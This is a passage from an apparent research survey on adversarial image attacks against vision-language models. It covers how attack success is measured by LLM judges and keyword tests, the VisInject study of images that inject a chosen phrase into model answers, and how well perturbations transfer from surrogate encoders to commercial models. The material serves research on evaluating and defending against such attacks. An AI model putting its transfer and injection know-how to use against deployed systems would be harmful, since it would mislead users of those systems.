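Changing the judge raised the success rate by 10 to 15 points, considerably more than the improvement the study was designed to measure. The better starting point raised the success rate under both judges, but by less under the GPT judge, because that judge had already passed most images and fewer were left to gain. The average score doesn't have this problem. On the first ImageNet set, it rose by 0.029 with one judge and 0.028 with the other.

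Which victim appears most vulnerable also depends on the judge. On the first ImageNet set and on ObjectNet, PRAFAttack from a random start had its highest success rate against Qwen3-VL according to the Qwen judge, but against Gemma 4 according to the GPT judge. Across all three collections, the judges' average scores were closest for Qwen3-VL's captions. This is consistent with a slight bias in the Qwen judge toward the style of its own model family, but the differences are small and could have another cause. The comparison doesn't include human judges, so it can't show which of the two is more accurate.

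What a score of 0.5 means therefore depends on the judge. Yuan and colleagues also use a pass mark of 0.5, but their judge is GPT-4o, so the two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Three versions of the keyword matching rate

Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate as a more objective addition to GPTScore. They labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", whereas earlier studies had checked whether an answer named the picture's "semantic main object" without clearly defining that term. GPT-4o looks for each keyword in the victim model's description. It accepts words with a similar meaning, such as "chew" for "bite", but has to quote the matching words, so a person can easily check the result.

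They report the share of images whose description matches at least 25%, 50% or 100% of the keywords. They describe the 25% level as at least one match, which is correct for up to four keywords. With five, one match is only 20%, which is below the threshold.

Later papers kept the name but changed the test. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, every target has three keywords, and GPT-4o lists those that the description mentions or implies. Accepting implied keywords is looser than requiring a similar meaning, since "A pet asleep next to its scratching post" arguably implies "cat" but doesn't contain a synonym for it. GPT-4o returns only the list and doesn't have to quote evidence.

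In the version by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o, rather than a person, chooses the keywords by extracting up to three concrete nouns from a description of the target picture. The evaluation then checks whether these nouns, or their synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet, appear in the description of the altered image. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting rate "judgment-free" because their other measure uses GPT-4o as a judge, but the rate still depends on GPT-4o's choice of keywords.

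This version is stricter in some ways and looser in others. "Couch" counts as "sofa", but "kitten" doesn't count as "cat", because WordNet lists a kitten as a separate concept. "Eating" can't be a keyword because it isn't a noun. If GPT-4o extracts only one noun, such as "cat", the three levels of the rate become the same test, and an answer that names the cat matches every keyword.

In practice, a GPTScore of 0.3 is about as demanding as one matching keyword. When the models described FRA-Attack's images, at least one keyword appeared for 73% of images on GPT-5.4, 92% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rates at a GPTScore of 0.3 were 75%, 94% and 84%, though the same images may not have passed both tests. The matching keyword could be "sofa", so passing either test doesn't guarantee that the model reported a cat.

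A different attack can also score higher at the stricter levels. On GPT-5, the version of VISTA that queries the victim model scored 97% by GPTScore, marginally above M-Attack's 96%. But GPT-5's descriptions matched at least two of the three keywords for 63% of M-Attack's images and only 39% of VISTA's.

None of the three versions checks for the original meaning. Applying the published rules to some possible answers shows where the tests differ. In this example, the original photograph shows a dog, the target picture shows a tabby on a sofa, and the keywords are "cat", "lying" and "sofa". The scores are what the rubric suggests, not measurements:

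| Victim's description of the altered image | Likely GPTScore | Keywords matched | Choice between "dog" and "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat lying on a sofa | 0.8 or more | 3 of 3 | Cat |
| A cat in the grass | 0.5–0.7 | 1 of 3 | Cat |
| A dog lying next to a cat on a sofa | 0.7 or more | 3 of 3 | Either |
| An empty sofa | 0.3–0.5 | 1 of 3 | Neither fits |
| A blurry, abstract pattern | 0.0–0.2 | 0 of 3 | Neither fits |

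### Half marks and forced choices

The last column of the table covers the test for VCP-Attack, the attack that uses a subspace. The judge in this test only decides whether an answer is closer to the target meaning or to the original, so it has no correct option for answers such as "an empty sofa" or "a blurry, abstract pattern".

Write t for the share of answers that express the target, u for the share that express neither meaning, and g for the probability that the judge assigns one of the latter to the target. The reported success rate is then

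t + g u

If the judge guesses at random, g is ½, and an attack that produced only unrelated answers would score 50%. VCP-Attack's success rate was 83.1% on commercial models and 94.2% on open models. Under this assumption, the true target rates must be at least 66.2% and 88.4%, because t and u can't add up to more than 100%. If g is closer to 1, the true rates could be much lower. An attack that pushes an image away from "dog" may well raise g in this way, since its unrelated answers are unlikely to resemble a dog.

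V-Attack scores answers on three levels, giving unclear ones 0.5 instead of counting them as successes or failures. This scores individual answers more fairly but makes the average hard to interpret. V-Attack's average of 0.57 for captions could mean that 57% of the captions expressed the target and the rest failed, or that 14% expressed the target and 86% were unclear (0.14 + 0.43 = 0.57). Publishing the share of answers at each level would resolve this.

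Unclear answers are common enough to affect scores. Li and colleagues examined failed attacks by three earlier methods and found that Gemini 2.0 described the image in vague terms, such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45% to 76% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 6% to 21% for GPT-4o. A judge that gave half marks to every vague description would score these failed attacks on Gemini between 0.22 and 0.38.

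### Disruption and injection in VisInject

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) scores the two effects separately. The attack is meant to make a model include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in its answers to ordinary questions about an image. Liu and Lao tested it on four open models and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the clean image and one about the altered image.

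The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates each pair of answers for influence and injection. Influence is how far the altered image changed the answer, rated as none, slight, substantial or complete. Injection is how much of the target appears in the new answer but not in the old one, rated as none, weak (a fragment of the theme), partial (a variant, such as "account number" instead of "card number") or confirmed (the phrase itself). The judge receives the two answers in random order because the order can affect a language model's verdict.

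Influence was substantial or complete in 46.6% of pairs. Some degree of injection occurred in 50 pairs, or 0.756%, and the phrase itself appeared in only two. A program that compares the text of the answers found a change in 66.4% of pairs, so a study that counted every changed answer as a success would have reported a success rate about 90 times the injection rate.

The 66.4% mostly reflects how many of the pairs came from one model, BLIP-2. The altered images never changed BLIP-2's answers, and it accounts for exactly a third of the pairs, so the other three models' answers must have changed in more than 99% of cases. The program also compares characters rather than meanings. It counts "a dog on the grass" and "a dog on the lawn" as different although the original meaning is intact, so disruption in this sense is a much weaker condition than removal.

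The ratio of 90 is also specific to this attack. A phrase is a narrower target than a cat, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that the second stage of their method, which transfers the signal to an ordinary photograph, loses some of the phrase's details. Attacks that aim at a target picture produce the target far more often. Reporting two numbers is useful whatever the size of the gap, because a single success rate can't show whether there is one.

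### Agreement between tasks

A caption can leave things out, so some studies ask for more than a caption. The TokRA study, for example, uses its four-question test for complete replacement. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* checks changed objects in several tasks, including captioning, detection and localisation. If a model writes "a cat on the steps", confirms that there is a cat and marks the place where the dog was, the caption is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording.

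As with IPGA's paired questions, separate success rates for each task give only a range for how often an attack succeeds in all of them. An attack that succeeds on 80% of images in each of three tasks could succeed in all three on anywhere from 40% to 80% of images. To support a claim about what the model sees, the evaluator has to count the images on which the attack succeeds in every task.

Different tests can agree that a model reports a cat without showing whether it means an animal or a picture of one. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a man with his dog, and the model now describes "a man in a T-shirt with a cat on it". A keyword test finds "cat", and the model chooses "cat" when forced to pick between dog and cat. If the model is asked whether the image contains a cat, either yes or no could be a reasonable answer. Asking where the cat is doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because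 a cat in the man's arms would be in the same place as a cat on his shirt.

An attack that produces only a printed picture of a cat has failed if the target meaning was an animal in the scene, although most of the tests would count it as a success. It has succeeded if the attacker only wanted the word "cat" in the caption. The target meaning must specify which of the two the attacker wanted before the evaluator can ask a further question, such as whether the cat is alive or printed.

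Text in an image raises the same problem. In Liu and Lao's tests, the few injections were concentrated in images that looked like screenshots or documents, where a model might naturally transcribe the text. For an election-related target, the word "PRESIDENT" counts as a weak injection even if the model only reports it as text on a page and the answer contains no claim about an election.

### Which scores people have checked

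*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* has the most informative check. Three people independently judged whether 300 answers, 100 each from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the target meaning, without knowing GPTScore's verdicts. The majority accepted 77.7% of the answers, and GPTScore, with a pass mark of 0.3, accepted 79.3%. The two agreed on 93.7% of the answers. These figures imply that GPTScore passed 12 answers that the majority rejected and failed 7 that the majority accepted.

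Raw agreement can mislead if nearly every answer passes. On GPT-5, people accepted 92% and GPTScore 93%, so the two would agree on 86% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For GPT-5, this is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64. For all 300 answers, kappa was 0.81, which is high.

The result supports 0.3 as a pass mark, at least for this judge and this attack. On GPT-5, however, only 35 of the same 100 answers mentioned or implied two or more of the target's three keywords. People accepted 92, so at least 57 accepted answers matched one keyword or none. Either many keywords were incidental details, or the annotators were as lenient as the pass mark. Each person gave only a yes or no, so the check doesn't show whether people would agree with scores of 0.5 or 0.7. It also doesn't distinguish injection from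 complete replacement.

The other checks are weaker. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the keyword results by hand but don't give an agreement rate. Yuan and colleagues compare GPTScore with keywords that GPT-4o extracted, and Shahgir and colleagues compare it with a second language model.

The "human labeller" in Liu and Lao's calibration was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. It rated 100 pairs of answers selected to cover the different models and questions. For the injection scale, Liu and Lao added 10 pairs that they already knew contained injections. Kappa was 0.64 for influence and 0.77 for injection. At an injection rate of 0.756%, 100 random pairs would contain fewer than one injection on average, so the injection kappa probably depends almost entirely on the 10 added pairs. The two language models could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

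## Embedding closeness and human judgement on ordinary images

An attacker who uses a photograph of a tabby as the anchor for "cat" assumes that pictures with nearby embeddings mean similar things to people. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on ordinary pictures and captions, not ones altered to fool an encoder. The results depend a good deal on what participants in each study judged.

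### Looking alike, being of a kind and being true

"Similar in meaning" can refer to at least three different judgements. The first is whether two pictures look alike, as a fox and a reddish dog in the snow do. The second is whether two things are of the same kind. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane are both dogs, although they look less alike than the fox and the reddish dog. The third is whether a sentence is true of a picture. "A dog is standing in front of a child" can be true of one photograph and false of another that shows the same dog and child.

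Cosine similarity gives a single graded number in all three cases, which suits some better than others. "An animal" is as true of a cat photograph as "a cat" is, but the two phrases have different embeddings and generally different cosines with the photograph. An attacker who wants the model to report a cat cares about kind and truth, but a picture anchor may mostly measure how alike two pictures look. Evidence that an encoder agrees with people about one of these judgements therefore doesn't necessarily support an anchor that relies on another.

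### Ratings of captions

The best evidence that embedding closeness agrees with human judgement concerns captions. Older automatic measures count the word sequences that a caption shares with captions written by people, and their scores can be badly misleading. In *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) give the example of two sentences, one about a child playing in the park with a kite and the other about a dog playing there with a ball. The sentences get a high score because they share most of their words, but they describe very different pictures.

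Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed comparing the caption with the picture itself. With E for CLIP's image encoder, T for its text encoder, x for the picture and c for the caption, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(E(x), T(c)), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosines they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4.

They compared the score with about 17,000 expert ratings, which ran from 1 (unrelated to the picture) to 4 (no errors). The correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.512. Tau is the share of caption pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, 0.512 means they agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs. The correlation was 0.538 on another collection of ratings and 0.344 on a set of yes-or-no judgements by crowd workers. These were good results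 for 2021, better than those of older measures that compared each caption with several written by people.

CLIPScore is much better at telling a wrong caption from a correct one than at choosing between two correct ones. In a test on pairs of captions written by people, it agreed with the majority preference in 99.3% of cases when one caption was wrong, but in only 56.5% when both were correct, where guessing would give 50%. The raters saw another caption instead of the picture, so their preferences between two correct captions may have had little to do with the picture. In a harder test by Hessel and colleagues, the wrong caption differed from the true one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle", and CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher in 87.2% of cases.

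A sentence anchor should therefore separate "a cat" from "a dog" fairly reliably, but it is a poor guide to which of several accurate descriptions of a cat fits best. If an attacker had five correct captions and kept the one with the highest cosine similarity, people might well prefer a different one.

### Paintings that almost match their prompts

Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, found the same contrast in a collection of 953 paintings that 12 image generators had made from 73 prompts. CLIP matched between 87% and 90% of the paintings to the correct prompt, depending on the version. People also compared paintings made from the same prompt and rated each as good, neutral or bad. But across nine versions of CLIP, the correlation between those ratings and the cosine was only 0.38 to 0.44, while different people's ratings had an average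 correlation of around 0.7 with each other. The gap may be larger than these figures suggest, since Asperti and colleagues compared CLIP with averaged ratings, which contain less random variation than one person's ratings.

One prompt was for two knights fighting on horseback, but the generator painted only one. People penalised this, yet the cosine stayed high. A simple linear model could predict almost nothing about visible defects, such as extra fingers, from the embeddings. Adding people's defect scores to the cosine raised the correlation to between 0.45 and 0.50. The raters had to consider subject, style and quality together, so some of the disagreement is about how well a painting is made rather than whether the prompt is true of it. The missing knight is a clearer failure because the prompt is false of that picture.

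This matters for attacks such as SGHA-Attack that generate pictures from a target sentence and rank them with CLIP. The ranking will probably remove pictures of the wrong subject but may keep one that leaves out half of what the sentence describes, so somebody should look at the pictures before the attack uses them as anchors.

### Tangrams and their descriptions

Both of these studies compare pictures with text. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) includes a small validation test for pairs of pictures. The paper studies how people agree on names for tangrams, black figures composed of simple geometric shapes. The team wanted to measure similarity with cosines and first checked them against people's choices. Each of 63 participants saw two pairs at a time and picked the more similar pair or answered that the two pairs were equally similar. Thirty-two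 participants judged pairs of tangrams and 31 judged pairs of descriptions.

A version of CLIP's image encoder fine-tuned on tangrams and their descriptions agreed with people on 71.1% of the tangram comparisons, so this is weak evidence about the ordinary CLIP encoder. It is also hard to judge how good 71.1% is, because we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The team collected 1,593 responses for 1,494 comparisons, so nearly every comparison was judged by only one person.

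The questions were also worded differently. Participants had to say which descriptions were more similar "in meaning", but for tangrams they only had to say which images were more similar. A participant might choose two figures because both resemble a walking person, or because both have a long diagonal edge.

For the descriptions, OpenAI's text encoder Ada agreed with people 83.6% of the time, the text encoder Sentence-BERT 66.1%, and the fine-tuned CLIP 64.8%. The scoring may have favoured Ada. It counted an answer of "equally similar" as a match whenever the two cosines differed by less than 0.1, which happens more often with an encoder whose cosines all lie close together. Ada also came first and CLIP last in a statistical model of people's choices that didn't use this cut-off.

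If this holds for ordinary captions, CLIP's text encoder is a reasonable source of anchors for images but a questionable tool for comparing two sentences. AttackVLM used it for both. An encoder trained only on text would probably be better for measuring how close a victim model's answer is to the target sentence.

### Why "cat" is closer to "dog" than "guide dog" is

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, give a striking example of how CLIP's text embeddings can disagree with people about kinds. They work on removing concepts from image generators, which requires knowing which phrases belong to a concept. These are some of their measurements for "dog":

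| Phrase | Cosine with "dog" | Distance from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| pet dog | 0.920 | 0.400 |
| cat | 0.912 | 0.419 |
| puppy | 0.912 | 0.419 |
| pig | 0.891 | 0.466 |
| wolf | 0.873 | 0.503 |
| guide dog | 0.855 | 0.539 |
| hound | 0.838 | 0.570 |
| domestic cat | 0.821 | 0.598 |

A guide dog is a dog and a cat is not, so the order is wrong as a measure of kind. Wording may be part of the reason, since adding "domestic" to "cat" lowers its cosine with "dog" from 0.912 to 0.821, even though most people already take "cat" to mean a domestic one. Context may also contribute, because "dog" and "cat" appear in similar captions, while "guide dog" is associated with a harness and a blind person.

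CLIP's training never compares two sentences directly, so the distances in the table don't show that a photograph of a guide dog would be nearer to "cat" than to "dog". The distances also come from single words and short phrases, and longer captions may behave differently.

Still, they are a problem for anyone who defines a semantic region as everything within a certain distance of a text anchor, because a region around "dog" wide enough to include "guide dog" also includes "cat", "pig" and "wolf". A list of phrases that people accept as names for dogs avoids this, and Xue and colleagues take a similar approach by having a language model write the list. The distance between two text anchors is also a poor measure of the size of a semantic transition, because turning a dog into a guide dog would count as a bigger change than turning it into a cat.

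### Word order, attributes and relations

One reason given earlier to distrust sentence anchors is that CLIP treats sentences as bags of words. The main evidence comes from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). They built more than 50,000 test cases, each with a picture, a correct caption and the same caption with two parts swapped. A model passes a case if it scores the correct caption higher, so guessing would pass 50% of them.

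When the swap involved attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door", CLIP chose the correct caption in 62% of cases. It scored 56% on spatial relations such as "behind" and 61% on verbs. These scores are even worse than they look, because many of the swapped captions are absurd and a model could reject some of them without using the picture. BLIP, which has a different design, scored 88% on attributes but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, and in one example it gave a probability of 81% to a caption in which the grass eats the horse.

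Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective. To pick the right caption for a photograph of a horse in a field from thousands of others, a model usually only needs to find the one that mentions a horse and grass. When the team shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections, most models lost very little of their ability to match captions with pictures. A model can therefore do well in training without learning to tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Performance on order and relations improved significantly when the team added captions with shuffled words to the training batches as wrong answers, along with very similar pictures, so the weakness is not a fixed property of contrastive training.

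CLIPScore correlates well with human ratings even though its encoder is very weak at detecting captions that have the right words in the wrong roles, probably because few of the bad captions in those ratings have this error and most get the subject wrong. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) tested CLIPScore and two related measures on captions that share most of their words but differ greatly in meaning. All three performed poorly despite their high correlation with human judgements.

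The nouns in an attacker's target sentence therefore account for most of its effect on the image. "A black cat on a red sofa" will pull the image towards cats and sofas, and probably towards black and red, but only weakly towards the cat being black rather than the sofa. Relations, such as the dog being behind the child, also have only a weak effect.

### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

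Comparing image embeddings avoids the problem of word order, but it can still miss visible differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained without text. Pictures that are close together in CLIP but far apart in DINOv2 probably differ in some visible way that CLIP has lost. The team inspected the pairs by hand and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

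In principle, a caption could still tell two such pictures apart, since their cosines with it could differ by as much as 0.32. In practice it often can't. The team sorted the differences into nine types and collected 15 pairs of pictures for each, with a short description of every picture. An encoder had to match both descriptions of a pair correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing each one separately. These are the results for three encoders on six of the types:

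| Difference between the pictures | OpenAI's CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Quantity | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Position and context | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| All nine types | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

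OpenAI's CLIP scored low partly because the team had used that encoder to find pairs on which it fails. The other two encoders are a fairer test of whether the problem is general, and they did better but still failed on most pairs. Size alone didn't help much, since an encoder with 5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's, scored 33.3%. With 15 pairs per type, one pair changes a score by 6.7 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

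These encoders all date from 2023 or earlier, so the newest ones might score differently. Some failures may be harder to train away than others. For example, Kang and colleagues' proof about negation concerns the form of a CLIP-style embedding space, not a particular trained model.

Language models that used these encoders tended to fail on the same types of difference. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation between CLIP's score on a type of difference and the model's own score was above 0.7. Both models are old by now, but the study shows why a picture anchor can be less specific than it looks. A photograph of three cats facing left may have almost the same embedding as one of two cats facing right. If the target meaning depends on a detail like number or direction, the attacker should check that the anchor's embedding changes when the detail does. Comparing CLIP with an encoder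 such as DINOv2 can help show whether CLIP is missing the detail.

### Pictures with words on them

An encoder can also put a picture close to a sentence that people would call false. In *Language-Biased Image Classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) printed 150 words, one at a time, in red across the middle of 274 pictures. When they used broad categories such as "animal" for both the words and the labels, the printed word changed CLIP's label in 92.8% of cases. With narrower categories such as "dog", it changed the label in 74.0% of cases.

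Printed words also affect people, who take longer to name the category of a picture when a wrong word is printed on it, and longer still when the word is related in meaning, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Lemesle and colleagues found no such effect of related meaning in CLIP. The words that changed its label were about as similar in meaning to the original label as the words that didn't. They conclude that CLIP's image encoder doesn't use a shared representation for a written word and the thing it names, even though it can embed both near the same caption.

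A high cosine between the word "cat" on a picture and the caption "a cat" can be correct by the standard of the training data, since people who caption a poster often repeat what is written on it. But an attacker who wants an animal in the answer should avoid target pictures that contain writing, such as a cat food advertisement. With such a target, part of the anchor would represent the word, and a high cosine could come from letter-like patterns instead of anything that resembles a cat. Choosing neighbours of a target picture automatically carries the same risk, because CLIP may select a picture for its text.

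### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

In all the failures so far, the cosine is a wrong measure of similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise the more basic objection that for some learned embeddings, cosines provide no definite measure at all. They studied linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which predict a customer's interest from the dot product of a customer vector and a film vector.

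Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the cosine between them is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every customer by 10, the dot product of each film with each customer stays the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the films are now at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98. If the training loss depends only on the predictions, it is the same for both versions, so an arbitrary choice of scale determines whether the films appear unrelated or nearly identical. Steck and colleagues show that one common way of penalising large weights still allows this rescaling. Another prevents it, but the cosines then depend on the form of the penalty.

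This doesn't carry over directly to CLIP, because CLIP's training loss depends on the cosines themselves. Stretching one coordinate of the image embeddings and shrinking the same coordinate of the caption embeddings would change the cosines, and so the loss.

The cosine between two images doesn't appear in CLIP's loss, but training still determines it indirectly. If two versions of CLIP gave every image the same cosine with every caption, and the images and captions were varied enough, the two sets of image embeddings could differ only by a rotation or a reflection, which doesn't affect the cosines between images. However, training never optimizes these cosines to match what people find similar.

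The objection does apply to some of the vectors inside a vision-language model. In the original LLaVA, for example, we could multiply one coordinate of every patch embedding by 10 and divide the matching entries of the projector matrix by 10. LLaVA's answers would stay the same, but the cosines between patches could change a lot. An anchor made from patch embeddings or from an intermediate layer may still work well in an attack, as many results show. But we have less reason to treat its cosines as a measure of meaning than the cosines between the final embeddings of an image and a caption, which CLIP's training adjusts directly.

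### Fitting embeddings to human judgements

Encoders can also be trained on people's judgements, as Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) did for pictures in *DreamSim*. They showed people a generated picture and two variations of it, asked which variation was more similar to the original, and fine-tuned existing encoders, including CLIP, to make the same choices. The three pictures generally show the same kind of thing, so the choices depend on pose, layout and colour as well as on details of the content. DreamSim therefore mainly measures whether pictures look alike.

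One large experiment reached the same main conclusions with DreamSim as with CLIP. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The two measures of similarity to the target had a correlation of 0.763, which leaves about 42% of the variation in one unexplained by the other (1 − 0.763² = 0.42). That matters little for an average over thousands of pictures but could matter for the choice of a single anchor. The team didn't collect similarity ratings from people, so the comparison also can't show which measure is closer to human judgement.

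*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses human judgements that depend more on what kind of thing a picture shows. In its main task, people see three pictures and pick the one that doesn't belong. Given a Chihuahua, a Great Dane and a fox, someone judging by kind picks the fox, while someone judging by colour might pick one of the dogs. The researchers first adjusted one model to fit a large set of such choices, then used it to label many more triplets and trained other encoders on these labels. The resulting encoders agreed better with people on both broad and fine distinctions.

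For an attacker who wants "any cat", this kind of encoder is more useful than DreamSim, which would be the better choice if the target were one particular cat in one particular pose. Neither is an obvious replacement for the surrogate in an attack, because a victim model's own encoder may have a different geometry. They seem more useful for selecting the reference pictures, where they would reduce the surrogate's influence over what counts as a cat. They wouldn't help with the failures involving word order and relations, because the people in both studies compared pictures only with other pictures and never judged whether a sentence was true.

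## Embedding closeness and human judgement on adversarial images

An attack that moves a photograph of a dog close to the anchor for "cat" does not necessarily make the photograph mean "cat". On ordinary images, the closer an embedding is to the "cat" anchor, the more likely people are to say that the picture shows a cat. Concluding from this that the altered photograph probably shows a cat assumes that the same relationship holds for images altered by an attack.

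The conclusion is false, because anyone who looks at the photograph still sees a dog, but both premises are defensible. The first holds fairly well for choosing which noun fits a picture, as CLIPScore's results on wrong captions suggest, and the attack makes the second true.

### Where the argument fails

Researchers tested the first premise on ordinary pictures, which nobody had altered to raise their cosines. An attack instead searches the images within the perturbation budget of one photograph for the highest cosine it can find. If the photograph shows a dog, people would describe nearly all of those images as a dog. The cosine varies a great deal among them, so within this set it can't predict what people see.

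This can happen even if an encoder agrees perfectly with people on ordinary pictures. In a toy example, let c be how strongly a picture shows a cat to a person, from 0 to 1. Let a and b be the strengths of two faint pixel patterns that practically never occur in photographs. One encoder scores "cat" as c + 10a and another as c + 10b:

| Image | What people see (c) | First encoder | Second encoder |
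|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The dog with a = 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The dog with a = b = 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The encoders agree with people and with each other on the two unaltered photographs, and no collection of ordinary photographs would reveal that they respond to a or b. But an attack that follows the first encoder's gradient will immediately change a, because raising a by 0.08 changes the score as much as replacing the dog with a cat.

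Rejecting implausibly high cosines wouldn't rescue the argument, because you can't tell from the cosine alone how an image was made. A cut-off would catch the images made with AttackVLM's sentence anchor, which had far higher cosines with the sentence than real illustrations of it. But the images made with its picture anchor had an average cosine that is normal for a good match, even though they showed something else.

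Another reply is that the image means "cat" to the encoder, regardless of what people see. This is acceptable as shorthand for "the embedding is near the anchor", but then the conclusion only repeats the second premise.

### From the surrogate to the victim

Attackers usually need only the victim model to report a cat, whether or not people see one. This requires the victim to respond to the altered image in much the same way as the surrogate, which in the toy example means responding to the same faint patterns.

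*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) tested images that an attack had altered to match a target text in ImageBind, an encoder for several media. The altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the target, compared with 0.09 for the unaltered images. Yet a classifier still gave 77% of the altered images their original label, down from 85% without the attack, and gave none the target label. When an image generator made new images from the altered images' embeddings, the classifier gave 62% of those the target label and none the original one. The generator uses ImageBind's embeddings and the classifier evidently doesn't, so the attack worked only on the generator.

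While choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues measured how much similarity carries over between encoders. They altered images on one encoder at a time and measured the similarity with the target on nine others, using 1,000 images. These are some of the results:

| Encoder used for the attack | Measured on CLIP, 16-pixel patches | CLIP, 32-pixel patches | DINOv2 Base | DINOv2 Large |
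|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | – | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 0.55 | – | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.37 | 0.31 | – | 0.51 |
| DINOv2 Large | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | – |

Over all ten encoders, the values run from 0.09 to 0.61. They are reported without the similarity before the attack, which probably differs between encoders. Levi and Gilboa's measurements imply that two arbitrary images already have a cosine of about 0.47 in CLIP, more than many of these values, so it is unclear how much of each value the attack produced. Comparisons within a column are safer because the measuring encoder stays the same. On DINOv2 Large, an attack computed on the other DINOv2 model reaches 0.51, while attacks computed on the two CLIP models reach only 0.13 and 0.09.

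The values also depend on the direction of transfer. An attack on the 32-pixel CLIP encoder reaches 0.55 on the 16-pixel one, but the reverse reaches only 0.37. Different starting similarities may explain some of this gap. If they don't explain all of it, no single number for how alike two encoders are could predict transfer, because that number would be the same in both directions.

Some of M-Attack-V2's results suggest that encoders may share a geometry because of their patch size, which is unrelated to meaning, rather than because they have learned similar meanings. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of surrogates against older commercial models. Images computed on two DINOv2 encoders, which use 14-pixel patches, succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude 3.7. Images computed on two CLIP encoders with 14-pixel patches did about the same, at 94% and 6%, but those computed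 on two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded 79% and 70% of the time. For Claude 3.7, patch size therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the surrogates had learned from text.

A closer embedding match on the surrogate models doesn't guarantee more success on the victim models. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network called SPARK to produce the pixel changes directly from an original and a target picture, in four steps that share the same weights. A version with separate weights for each step, and four times as many parameters, matched the targets better on the surrogates but succeeded on 50.8% of images against six open victim models, compared with 53.4% for the smaller network.

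The larger network also had the lower loss on pictures held back from training, so it hadn't just memorized its training pictures. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the surrogate encoders, which were the same in training and validation. Another training run might reverse the small difference in success, but there is no sign that the better match helped.

Attacking more encoders at once helps. PRAFAttack succeeded on 61.6% of images against the six open models with three surrogates, and on 72.6% with five. The larger set also included an encoder from the same model family as one of the victims, so the number of surrogates wasn't the only difference. In the toy example, an attack on many encoders, each with its own faint pattern, has to divide its budget among those patterns, so changes that affect all the encoders become more worthwhile. Those changes aren't necessarily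 visible to people.

### Noticing a change and seeing a cat

Studies of how visible an attack is measure only whether people notice the change. A person can notice that something is wrong with a photograph without seeing a cat in it, and a faint hint of a cat may influence someone who notices nothing.

Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 photographs, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each as altered or clean. Participants identified 42% of the altered photographs at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates understate how visible the changes were, because participants were reluctant to call anything altered. They gave that label to only 2% of the clean photographs at the larger budget and 6.9% at the smaller one. An altered photograph was therefore about 21 times as likely as a clean one to be labelled altered at 16/255, and four times as likely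 at 8/255.

In a second study, ten people saw 40 photographs, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They were told that exactly half were altered, although all of them were. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% from an attack called SSA-CWA, 30% of M-Attack's and 32% of M-Attack-V2's. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not what share of each attack's images looked unaltered.

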